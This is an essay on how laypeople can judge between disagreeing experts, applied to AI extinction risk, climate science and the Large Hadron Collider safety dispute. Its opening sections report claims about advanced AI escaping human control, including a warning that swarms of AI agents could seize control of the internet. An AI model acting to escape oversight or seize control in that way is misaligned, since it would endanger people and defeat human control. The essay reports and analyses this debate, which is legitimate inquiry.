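# How laypeople can judge between experts who disagree about AI risk

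## The question of which expert to trust

The novice/expert problem is whether a novice can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another when the two contradict each other, without first becoming an expert too. It belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. A novice, or layperson, is someone who cannot assess a claim from their own knowledge of the field, or does not trust themselves to. Jurors face the problem when two forensic scientists disagree, and patients face it when two doctors do. Many people now face it with artificial intelligence, because researchers disagree about what AI systems can do and disagree even more about whether such systems could one day kill everyone.

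In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic (alignment means keeping AI systems in line with what people intend), put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he added that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control. That autumn the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor republished a 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). They argue that no validated model or method produces such estimates, that the estimates present vague fears as quantities, and that governments should not act on them.

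These claims give a voter or a legislator opposite advice about how much weight the warning deserves, though they are not exact opposites. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no lower figure of their own, and Hubinger's number could be a guess and still be roughly right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives rival figures from an expert panel, which puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The institute contrasts these with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction that it attributes to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But Axios, the outlet to which Amodei gave the number, reports him talking about things going "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. Novices often learn even the experts' positions second hand, in wording that has changed from the original.

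### What the novice cannot use

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) set out the problem in the form philosophers still discuss, though Plato had raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In Goldman's version, a novice must choose between two people who contradict each other and who may not have the expertise they claim. The novice either has no opinions on the disputed matter or has too little confidence in them to rely on them, and lacks the time, money or ability to study the field before deciding. The novice must therefore judge mainly from facts about the two people and how they reached their opinions.

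Goldman compares this with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it. Goldman points out that this principle doesn't help here, because it supports both speakers and the hearer cannot believe both.

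Judging an expert is easier for other experts, who can use a method the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher calls calibration. A physicist decides how far to trust a colleague by comparing his claims with her own beliefs about physics. For people she cannot assess this way, she relies on the opinions of colleagues she has already assessed, so her judgment still starts from her own beliefs. A machine-learning researcher can similarly test Hubinger's arguments against her own experience of training models, but a schoolteacher usually can't.

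Hardwig was more pessimistic about what laypeople can do. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he argued that a layperson can rationally believe something without having or even understanding the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons. The layperson must then defer to the expert, since they can raise an objection but can't tell whether it is any good. When experts disagree, Hardwig held that the layperson must suspend belief or, failing that, choose a side by some "admittedly nonrational" route. In a 1991 paper, he described this kind of trust as at least partially blind.

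Goldman answers that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think the expert's case is better founded than her opponent's. Goldman and Hardwig disagree less than the word "blind" suggests. Hardwig concedes in a footnote that a layperson who can rank the experts may defer to the best of them, though the best will sometimes disagree too. He also lets a layperson refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is arguing in bad faith. Both concessions rely on reasons of the kind Goldman describes. The two philosophers still differ over how often a novice can find such reasons, which will vary from one dispute to the next.

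### Expertise and the reputation for it

The novice hopes to find an objective expert. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs in a domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. She must also have a substantial body of true beliefs by an absolute standard, and be able to work out true answers to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom people widely believe to be an expert in that sense. Grundmann notes in *Experts* that a person can be one kind of expert without being the other, as with charlatans, who lack the competence, and unrecognised geniuses, who lack the reputation.

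Tying expertise to truth causes trouble when the main question is still open. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will escape human control. Under Goldman's strict definition, a person who is largely wrong about a field's central questions is not an expert in it, so an observer may be unable to tell which researcher qualifies until the question is settled. Goldman therefore allows a weaker sense of the word for anyone who knows the evidence and the state of the debate thoroughly, whatever they conclude. Hardwig had avoided the problem by defining experts through sustained inquiry. Grundmann objects that truth-based definitions would also make a man an expert mathematician if he had a brilliant mathematician friend on call. He instead bases expertise on the evidence people possess and their skill in reasoning from it. Hubinger, Narayanan and Kapoor plausibly all count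 as experts under these looser definitions, so the definitions don't help a novice choose between them.

### Statements that become checkable

Much of any expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check, as opposed to exoteric statements, which a novice can. Some esoteric statements use technical vocabulary that outsiders don't understand, but many are in plain words. "AI could kill all humans" is easy to understand, which may make it seem easier to judge than it is.

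The same statement can be esoteric (laypeople can't check it) at one time and exoteric (they can) at another. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone on the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell on the day. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, novices can infer that she knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy. Luck is a poor explanation for success when there are innumerable possible answers, as there were when engineers had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the Moon.

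Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use, without claiming that the list is complete:

- The experts' arguments let a novice see who answers the other side's points and who leaves them standing, even if the novice cannot judge the points themselves.
- Agreement from other experts can favour one side, provided that those experts did not simply copy their opinion from someone already in the count.
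- Appraisals by "meta-experts", people who assess the experts' expertise, reach the novice as direct ratings or as credentials such as degrees and professional accreditation.
- Interests and biases give a reason to discount an expert who stands to gain from one answer, or whose whole field leans one way.
- Track records show how often an expert was right about earlier questions whose answers the novice can now check.

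Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but he admits that novices can rarely get them and calls his overall conclusion "decidedly mixed". The philosopher Neil Levy is more pessimistic. Credentials cannot help a novice choose between Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award and disagree about the danger of AI.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, object that Goldman's approach assumes competent, unbiased novices. Drawing on Hugo Mercier's work on how people assess messages, they report that people do use cues much like Goldman's, such as past performance and the majority view. But people also accept a message more readily when it fits what they already believe. This is a serious complication for AI, because someone who finds human extinction absurd on its face will give less weight to every expert who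 predicts it. That person is then relying on an opinion from inside the field, which Goldman's novice is not entitled to do.

### Capability claims and danger claims

AI experts make two kinds of claims, and a novice can check one kind much more easily than the other. Capability claims are about what AI systems can do now or will do by a stated date. Danger claims are about the harm these systems will or may cause, up to human extinction.

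Claims about AI capabilities can often be checked within months. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends in AI had long predicted that AI systems would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, Alexander reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, citing a benchmark and a tournament. A novice still has to trust whoever ran these tests, but can understand the results without knowing machine learning theory. Alexander adds that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of question, such as what would happen *if* a given party won an election.

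Danger claims resist this treatment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them predict something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that the waiting is a poor tactic when the prediction is the death of all humans. (P(doom) is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Less obviously, waiting teaches very little even if everyone survives. Take Hubinger's figure as exactly 10 per cent over ten years and set against it an invented rival who says 0.1 per cent. Survival until 2036 has a probability of 0.9 on Hubinger's view and 0.999 on the rival's. The likelihood ratio, meaning the probability of the evidence if the rival is right divided by its probability if Hubinger is right, is

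0.999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11.

After ten years of waiting, a novice who began by giving each view a 50 per cent chance of being the right one would give the rival's view only about 53 per cent.

One way round the difficulty is to ask about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's new dashboard collects AI models' forecasts of harms that AI might cause, which Harford says range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. But a novice can't tell from those results whether success with smaller losses makes a forecaster more credible about extinction.

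Some warnings are hard to test even though they give a date. In September 2026, Amodei warned that AI agents acting as a swarm could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months unless companies gave more time to safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). If nothing happens in that time, Amodei can credit the safeguards, and his critics can reply that the danger never existed.

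A good record of predicting AI capabilities does not automatically support an expert's claims about danger. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews one earlier set of predictions about AI in 2026 and finds that the technical ones held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. This matters because how much harm AI does will depend on governments and companies as well as on the technology.

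### Why AI risk is a hard case

Three features of AI risk make the novice's position worse than it is with eclipses. First, no settled field of study covers the question. Astronomers study eclipses, but extinction by AI raises questions about machine learning, security, politics and forecasting, and no degree covers them all. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI will cause extinction, or a comparably grave and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the most pessimistic answers, 60 to 80 per cent, came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers in Gothenburg. Some respondents called the evidence for catastrophe very weak, and others said that too little is known to give any estimate. An outsider will find it hard to tell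 whether a mathematician who answers this question is speaking within his field.

There are also no past cases of extinction by AI from which to estimate the risk, whereas an insurer can price house fires because many houses have burned. Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios explains that researchers can use a figure of 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But an airline passenger who heard Boeing's head of safety give a 10 per cent chance of a crash would take it as a reason to get off the plane.

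Finally, many of the experts work for companies whose products they are assessing. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people read it as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing. Such interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The direction of any bias is less clear with AI than with drugs, since a warning may alarm customers and regulators or may advertise how powerful the product is.

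Discounting everyone on a company payroll would also mean giving less weight to the people who see new models first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months ahead. In Goldman's courtroom analogy, the company researcher is a witness who was at the scene but also has a stake in the verdict.

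This report includes the following disputes because, in each one, a single cue is the main basis for deciding which expert to trust. Two of them predate the current argument about AI.

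## Climate change, where the cues seem to work

Climate change is an easier test of the cues than AI, because the experts largely agree and a novice can find out that they do. Even so, a 2010 Gallup poll found that 50 per cent of Americans believed human activity had caused global warming, down from 61 per cent three years earlier. Only half thought that most scientists believed warming was happening at all.

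In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treated such figures as a challenge to democracy. Governments should base climate policy on good science, and voters should be able to accept the policy for good reasons, but most voters can't check the science. She answered that they don't need to, as long as they can tell which scientists to trust and whether those scientists agree. She held that this must be easy enough for a novice with a high-school education who can use a search engine but looks no further than the first few results and the prominent links in them.

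### Whom to trust, and whether they agree

To judge expertise, Anderson offers a ladder with eight rungs, from lowest to highest:

1. Laypeople.
2. People with a first degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied science.
3. Scientists with a doctorate in some other field.
4. Scientists from another field whose skills bear on the question, such as a statistician who checks the field's statistics.
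5. Scientists with a doctorate in the field itself.
6. Scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field.
7. Scientists whose findings other experts in the field use in their own work.
8. Leaders of the field, who developed its accepted theories or standard methods. Major prizes and election to a national academy are signs of this.

The weight a novice should give someone's opinion rises most when that person starts doing research in the field. On a subject as technical as climate science, a doctorate in another field counts for little.

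An expert may know the truth and not tell it, so the novice also looks for signs of dishonesty. These include taking money from a company with a stake in the answer, faking data, using misleading statistics and persistently misrepresenting opponents. Anderson also tests for what she calls epistemic responsibility, meaning that scientists answer to other researchers for their claims. Scientists fail this test if they refuse to share data without good reason, or go to the press before making their case to other experts. Promoting a notorious crackpot theory in another field, such as the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, also counts against them.

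Another way to fail is to keep repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without answering the refutation. Her example is a man who denies evolution and says that no fossils show a transition between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of whale ancestors in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. If the man just repeats his claim, a listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that he hasn't replied. But suppose he answers, falsely, that two of these ancestors were reptiles. The listener can no longer fault him on this ground, so the test doesn't identify people who invent an answer to an objection.

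Once novices have identified trustworthy experts, they can check whether those experts agree. Anderson regards disagreement as normal and useful in new research, so she advises laypeople to suspend judgment until the vast majority of a diverse group of researchers agree on a conclusion. She thinks laypeople should then accept it, even if a handful of scientists dissent or a few members of the majority turn out to have been careless or dishonest. Novices can recognise a consensus from reviews of the published research, surveys of experts, or statements by bodies such as national academies.

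### A web search in April 2010

Anderson tried the criteria on global warming by searching for the phrase on Google. The top result that lasted was the Wikipedia article, which linked to others on scientific opinion and on the controversy. From these she learned that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, had put the chance that humans caused most of the recent warming at 90 per cent or more. The historian Naomi Oreskes had reviewed peer-reviewed papers in 2004 and found that 75 per cent endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. The other 25 per cent dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position. Thirty-two national science academies had also endorsed the theory.

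Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman found in a survey that 97 per cent of climatologists who actively published on climate change thought human activity contributed significantly to it. Respondents with less expertise agreed less often. William Anderegg and colleagues found almost the same figure among researchers with at least 20 papers on climate science, and those who were unconvinced had published half as much as the others. This pattern would appear if knowing the evidence led people to accept the theory, but it would also appear if the field shut out dissenters.

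Anderson argues in a note that if journals were rejecting sound papers by dissenters, the dissenters could publish a collection of those papers with the referees' comments and their own rebuttals, but they had not done so.

Through the search, she could also assess lists of dissenting scientists. The best known was the Oregon Petition, which claimed 31,072 signatures in 2008. About 12 per cent of the signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science, and fewer than 5 per cent claimed a doctorate in a subject related to climate. *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 signers who claimed such doctorates and found one active researcher among them. Six others said they would no longer sign. The organisers had sent out the petition with a report laid out to look like an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, including a false volume number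 and publication date.

The two sides also differed in how they treated mistakes. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann and two colleagues published a reconstruction of past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere, known as the "hockey stick" because the line rises steeply at the end. Two critics attacked it in 2003. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated, found errors and confirmed the substance of the result. Mann published corrected work with better data, and other scientists found the same unprecedented warming by other methods. Opponents ignored this and kept alleging fraud in the 1998 paper. A novice can follow these events without being able to judge a temperature reconstruction.

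The Gallup figures need explaining if the search is so easy. Anderson holds that people can judge experts but are often not inclined to. Newspapers that "balance" climate scientists with industry-funded sceptics suggest a deep division among scientists that doesn't exist, and Americans increasingly live among people who share their politics.

Values also affect whom people accept as an expert. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate science authors. When an author warned of high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy expert, against 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors said the risk was low, 51 per cent of the first group and 86 per cent of the second called them trustworthy experts. Everyone saw the same credentials,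 so a reminder to look at them would probably not have helped much.

### Levy's reply

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, denies that novices have the capacity in the cases where they need it. His argument has five steps:

1. When a dispute persists, people with real credentials and persuasive arguments stand on both sides.
2. To decide whose credentials, arguments, supporters, finances or record deserve more trust, one needs knowledge of the field and how it works.
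3. Novices lack that knowledge.
4. People who settle questions without the relevant expertise are unreliable, even if they are experts in something else. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing when an expert does it.
5. A novice who uses the cues to choose a side is therefore at least as unreliable as the trespassing expert, and should not rely on the result.

Levy's example for the first step is Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who supported campaigns against mainstream science. Opponents of COVID vaccines similarly advertise the credentials of Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Anderson can reply that her ladder ranks people within a field, so an eminent physicist may rank low on it for climate. But Levy answers this in a note on William Happer, another physicist, who denies that humans are changing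 the climate. Climate science draws heavily on physics, so a novice can't infer from Happer's profession that he is outside his field.

Credentialed dissent is sometimes produced deliberately. *Merchants of Doubt*, by Oreskes and Erik Conway, traces organised efforts to obscure scientific findings on subjects from tobacco smoke to global warming. Drawing on the book, Levy notes that the organisers recruit willing scientists, found institutions that parallel the real ones and hand out their own prizes. The tobacco industry also paid for research that drew attention to real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and such research can be accurate yet leave the public with a false belief about cigarettes.

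Levy defends the second step cue by cue. In a debate, a well-prepared lobbyist may perform better than a genuine expert with no debate training. Agreement among experts is evidence, but climate sceptics attribute it to groupthink. Scientists properly rely on one another's work, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they rely on it too much. If the novice asks other experts for an appraisal, she needs a way to choose them too.

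Experts' interests are also hard for a novice to compare. Sceptics may take money from oil companies, but many climate scientists depend on research grants and all of them care about their reputations. Defenders of the consensus often say that anyone who disproved it would become famous. Levy replies that disproving it would take years of research and the help of many laboratories, which would be hard to get if scientists really were under pressure to conform. He doesn't believe that climate scientists are as compromised as the lobbyists, but he claims that a novice who is truly unsure could not work this out.

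Even past outcomes can be hard to assess. Levy cites research linking the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Other research finds that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If experts still can't agree on how many deaths a recession caused, a novice will struggle to tell which economist predicted its effects correctly.

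### Trust that spreads from earlier trust

Levy accepts that people often gain knowledge by using the cues. He thinks the cues extend trust that a person already has. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust their graduates, and someone who trusts the major journals will believe what they report. Climate sceptics reason in the same way from different starting points. A viewer of Fox News and a reader of the *New York Times* both see an expert introduced by title and institution, and both respond sensibly. One of them started with a worse source, and he won't discover this by checking credentials more carefully.

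So Levy would focus on improving the environment in which people choose whom to trust. As towns grew and buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller, societies developed substitutes for personal reputation, such as trade associations and stock exchanges. He wants equivalents for knowledge that would give reliable news sources a wider reach and make genuine experts easier to notice than charlatans. He admits that this could give governments or companies a dangerous amount of power. The proposal also requires somebody to decide which sources are reliable, and a public that distrusts those people will distrust their decisions.

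Alexander Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* (2016) studies situations in which experts know more than their listeners and may gain by misleading them. The listener has to judge both whether the expert is competent and whether she is sincere, and evidence of one doesn't establish the other. A degree, for example, is weak evidence of sincerity, and industries have even set up "peer-reviewed" journals to support the experts they favour. Guerrero still thinks a novice can be justified in believing an expert who has a good record of honesty and a good record of success that outsiders can check.

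Such records are usually hard to find, and Guerrero is less confident than Anderson that Wikipedia will supply them. He suggests a public Database of Experts that would list each person's credentials, past successes and failures, and any evidence of dishonesty, and would mark contested entries. A court or newspaper could draw a hundred qualified people from it at random and ask them all the same question, which would stop either side from choosing its own witnesses. Guerrero acknowledges that this would not help if everyone in the field had the same financial interest.

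Johnny Brennan also takes a middle position. He argued in 2020 that novices find Anderson's criteria much harder to use than she expects, and that people who already hold wrong opinions need the criteria most but are least likely to apply them well. He recommends that novices examine themselves as well as the experts, for instance by asking whether they are resisting a correction because they dislike it. He called his optimism "reserved", and after criticism from Jamie Watson and Martin Hinton, he conceded in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective that they were right to temper it further. The people he most wants to reach may be the least willing to doubt themselves, as his advice requires.

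### How much the argument proves

Levy calls expert agreement genuine evidence and grants that the cues screen out some bad testimony. He neither claims nor shows that the cues carry no information. It is harder to say how well they work once somebody has set out to confuse the dispute.

Laypeople can still learn something about which side is right, because some kinds of evidence are harder to fake than others. A large field will probably contain at least one eminent dissenter whether its main theory is true or false, so a layperson learns almost nothing from the existence of a dissenter like Seitz. A campaign needs only a few such people, but it would have much more trouble producing a survey in which most publishing climatologists rejected human-caused warming. The first step of the argument, that there are credentialed people on both sides, is true of climate change but leaves out how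 many are on each side.

Some invented figures show the strength and the limit of this reply. Suppose a novice thinks the probability of 97 per cent agreement among climate scientists is 0.8 if humans are warming the planet and 0.1 if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so a novice who began at 50 per cent should move to about 89 per cent. Another novice is convinced that climate scientists would say the same thing whatever the truth was, so she replaces 0.1 with 0.75. The ratio falls to about 1.07, and the same survey moves her from 50 per cent to only 52. She has applied the cue correctly, but she already distrusted the field, and the survey can do very little to change that. Levy is right on this point, and it explains why campaigns against a science put so much effort into attacking the scientists' independence.

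The comparison with trespassing is less convincing. Levy defines a trespasser as an expert who settles a question from his own assessment of the evidence instead of relying on testimony. A novice who notices that fewer than one in twenty signers of the Oregon Petition claim a relevant doctorate has not assessed any evidence about the climate. Goldman gives a simpler case, in which a person with his eyes shut hears someone describe passing cars, then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. He can stop believing the description without knowing anything about cars. The novice can discount the petition in the same way. The comparison with trespassing holds up better when a novice tries to decide whether a research grant has biased a climate model, because that requires knowledge of the science.

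Levy has another reason for thinking that the cues fail in long disputes. He writes of track records that "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". This assumes that people try the cues, but he also says that neither the average Fox viewer nor the average *Times* reader has checked an expert's credentials or record. A public dispute can last for decades because few people check, and in that case its length is little evidence of what they would find if they did. Levy would answer that each outlet picks experts whom its audience would trust after checking. That is plausible for a committed audience but less so for someone who hasn't taken a side.

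People may not always need to trust someone already to learn whom to trust. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte used a large set of real people's probability judgments to simulate communities whose members begin without labels telling them who is an expert. Members gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them. The communities learned whom to defer to, and learned faster when members shared information about reputations. But this kind of learning works only if people can find out who was right.

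### What climate science has and AI risk lacks

Climate science is a mature field with its own journals, professional societies and standard methods, and the upper rungs of Anderson's ladder depend on all of these. Nobody can assign people to those rungs in the same way when the subject is human extinction by AI. For example, the Chalmers mathematicians in the Nordic survey have no obvious place on the ladder. Guerrero notes that some kinds of expertise have no track record of success because the field is too young or because people don't agree on what success would be, and both reasons apply to forecasting an AI catastrophe.

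Climate scientists can also measure what they disagree about, and measure it again when someone objects. In the hockey-stick dispute, separate groups used different methods to check the same temperatures. AI researchers repeatedly measure what their systems can do, but capability scores don't measure the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that no validated method exists for estimating that chance.

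The Nordic experts also fell far short of the 97 per cent agreement on climate change in Anderson's surveys. A novice who repeated Anderson's web search for AI risk would find eminent people disagreeing and no consensus to adopt.

The philosopher Michael Fuerstein raised a similar problem with Anderson, using the example of supply-side economics. A web search on the subject produced a confusing mass of terminology and no clear report of agreement. She replied that economists did agree that tax cuts at current American rates don't pay for themselves, and that knowledgeable citizens had failed to make this easy to find. Better public information would solve that problem, but it can't do the same for AI risk, because the experts have reached no agreement to publicise. Anderson's rule for such cases is to suspend judgment. A voter may be able to do that, but a legislator with an AI bill before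 her has to vote on it or let it lapse, and either choice has consequences if one side's experts are right.

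## The Large Hadron Collider and a catastrophe without precedent

The Large Hadron Collider is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel near Geneva. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built it to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine had reached. From 2008, opponents asked courts in Switzerland, Germany, Hawaii and Strasbourg to stop it because they feared that the collisions could destroy the Earth. Like a legislator, a judge in such a case can't suspend judgment, because refusing to act lets the machine start.

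The physicists who called the collider safe ranked far above its critics on Anderson's ladder, and they agreed with one another. But they also wanted to run the collider. A novice had to decide how much weight to give their agreement, with no earlier catastrophe to check it against.

### Three arguments for safety

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), by a law professor, gives the fullest account of the dispute. The dispute began with an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island. In 1999 Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether RHIC might create black holes, regions where gravity is so strong that nothing escapes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he raised the possibility that RHIC might produce strangelets, hypothetical specks of matter that could in theory convert the planet into a dense ball about 100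 metres across. He called such a disaster "not plausible".

Newspapers covered the story, and RHIC's laboratory asked Wilczek and three other physicists for a report. In their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they argued that theory alone excluded the danger. They added that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. They also said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make a black hole.

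The reassurance about black holes was challenged two years later. In 2001 Steven Giddings and other theorists suggested that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the new collider at CERN might make a black hole every second. A panel appointed by CERN accepted this possibility in 2003, but concluded that the black holes would evaporate at once by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Nobody had observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped to convince physicists that it was real, wrote with a colleague that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question".

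Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, worked out what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. In a universe with seven or more dimensions, a black hole would need billions of years to consume the Earth. In a universe with only five, it could take as little as 300,000 years. They thought that was too short to be reassuring, so they turned to cosmic rays for stronger evidence.

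The basic argument for the collider's safety is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays hit the Earth at energies above the collider's, and CERN's safety group estimated that these collisions had already equalled about a hundred thousand of the collider's full research programmes. But a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost standing still, so anything the collision creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth. At the collider, two beams meet nearly head-on, and a black hole might emerge slowly enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop even a fast one. They identified eight white dwarfs, the compressed remains of stars, which dangerous black holes would have destroyed long ago.

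A novice can follow the simple version of the argument, but it has a gap. The version that fills the gap is so technical that John Ellis, a member of the safety group, doubted that physicists from other fields could follow it.

A novice could still notice that the wording grew stronger. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group drew on their paper and wrote of "no conceivable danger" in its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). A CERN committee then announced, with no better evidence than Giddings and Mangano had, that the work excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes.

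Johnson treats the whole sequence as CERN abandoning each argument once somebody had weakened it. That is too harsh on the last step, because the 2008 review still gives evaporation as the first reason for safety and adds the astronomical argument in case black holes turn out to be stable. *Probing the Improbable*, by the Oxford researchers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), describes Giddings and Mangano's case as several layers, each meant to hold if the one before it fails. People who keep their conclusion while changing their reasons may be defending a decision they had already made, or they may have been right all along and kept improving the proof.

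The critics' claims differed too. Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who had trained in immunology, calculated that the world might end just over five years after the first full-energy collisions. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, argued only that "a residual catastrophic risk" remained, and proposed raising the energy in small steps. Giddings and Mangano replied to one of Plaga's two main arguments within 19 days, but had not answered the other when Johnson wrote. They may have had no answer, or they may have thought a reply would make a weak argument look respectable.

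### The judge as novice

The courts mostly avoided ruling on the physics. The Swiss case failed because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for emergency measures in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. Wagner and Luis Sancho sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider in the U.S. District Court in Hawaii. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed their case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), because American involvement was too slight for the environmental law they relied on to apply. She accepted, however, that the suit reflected "disagreement among scientists".

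An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It ruled that Wagner had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", and that speculative fear of future harm does not entitle anyone to sue (quoted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court*, 2010). The court could reach this conclusion without studying black holes. But people who fear something unprecedented will usually struggle to show that their fear is more than speculation.

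Laypeople could assess some of the evidence in the case without knowing physics. Physicists including two Nobel laureates told the appeals court that the plaintiffs had misread their earlier submission as support, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Amicus Brief Summary* (2009). The foundation wrote the brief and opposed the lawsuit, but the physicists were the best authorities on what they had meant. Unruh also told the *New York Times* that critics who cited him had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. A critic who relies on an expert's authority has a weak case once that expert rejects the critic's conclusion.

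Johnson asks what a judge should do if a case like this reached a full hearing, and he mentions "artificially intelligent machines" as one possible source of such cases. American courts screen scientific testimony partly by asking whether the theory is testable and whether other scientists accept it. But the plaintiffs in the collider case wanted to prevent the test. Johnson also argues that general acceptance among particle physicists counts for almost nothing when the same physicists want the experiment to go ahead. Every expert witness would have a personal stake in the outcome, fearing for either their career or their life.

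Weighing costs against benefits doesn't settle the matter. Richard Posner, a federal judge, calculated that RHIC would produce a net loss of $100 million once he included the risk of extinction. When Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses, the yearly value of the research and the price of a human life, with others he thought equally reasonable, the loss became a gain of $1.1 billion.

He therefore proposes that courts examine the people and the process behind the science, under four headings:

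- Defective theory, which is more likely when the theory is new or physicists are still revising it quickly.
- Faulty work, such as slips in calculation, bad observations or unsafe assumptions.
- Credulity and neglect, where group loyalty or habits of mind stop honest people from seeing a danger.
- Bias and influence, where ambition or self-interest gives people a reason to play a danger down.

Johnson finds material for all four. CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it. Many physicists lost their jobs, and Johnson thinks those who remained in the field learned to stand together. The physicist Francesco Calogero complained in 2000 that most colleagues he consulted about RHIC cared more about public relations than about scientific objectivity.

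The physicists' safety arguments also contained plain mistakes. Three CERN theorists had written that it was safe to run RHIC "for 500 million years". Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed out that their calculation was compatible with a high probability of destruction over that period. Ord and colleagues give the theorists' upper limit as two in a billion per year. Over 500 million years, a yearly risk of that size adds up to about a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe, which a layperson can check with a calculator. Wilczek's group had described an upper limit of one in 5,000 as a comfortable margin, and revised its paper after Kent objected.

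Johnson doesn't conclude that a court should have stopped the collider. He calls a disaster unlikely, but plausible enough to deserve a hearing.

His proposal is better at showing when to discount an assurance than at showing that something is dangerous. CERN's physicists would have wanted to run the collider whether or not it was safe, so their desire to run it is not evidence of danger. Lying about a danger would have put their own lives at risk, so carelessness and wishful thinking are more serious worries than deliberate deception. Levy would object that recognising groupthink in a field takes knowledge of that field. A court can at least order people to produce documents and answer questions under oath, whereas an ordinary novice has to rely on what CERN and its critics choose to publish.

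### Allowing for a flawed argument

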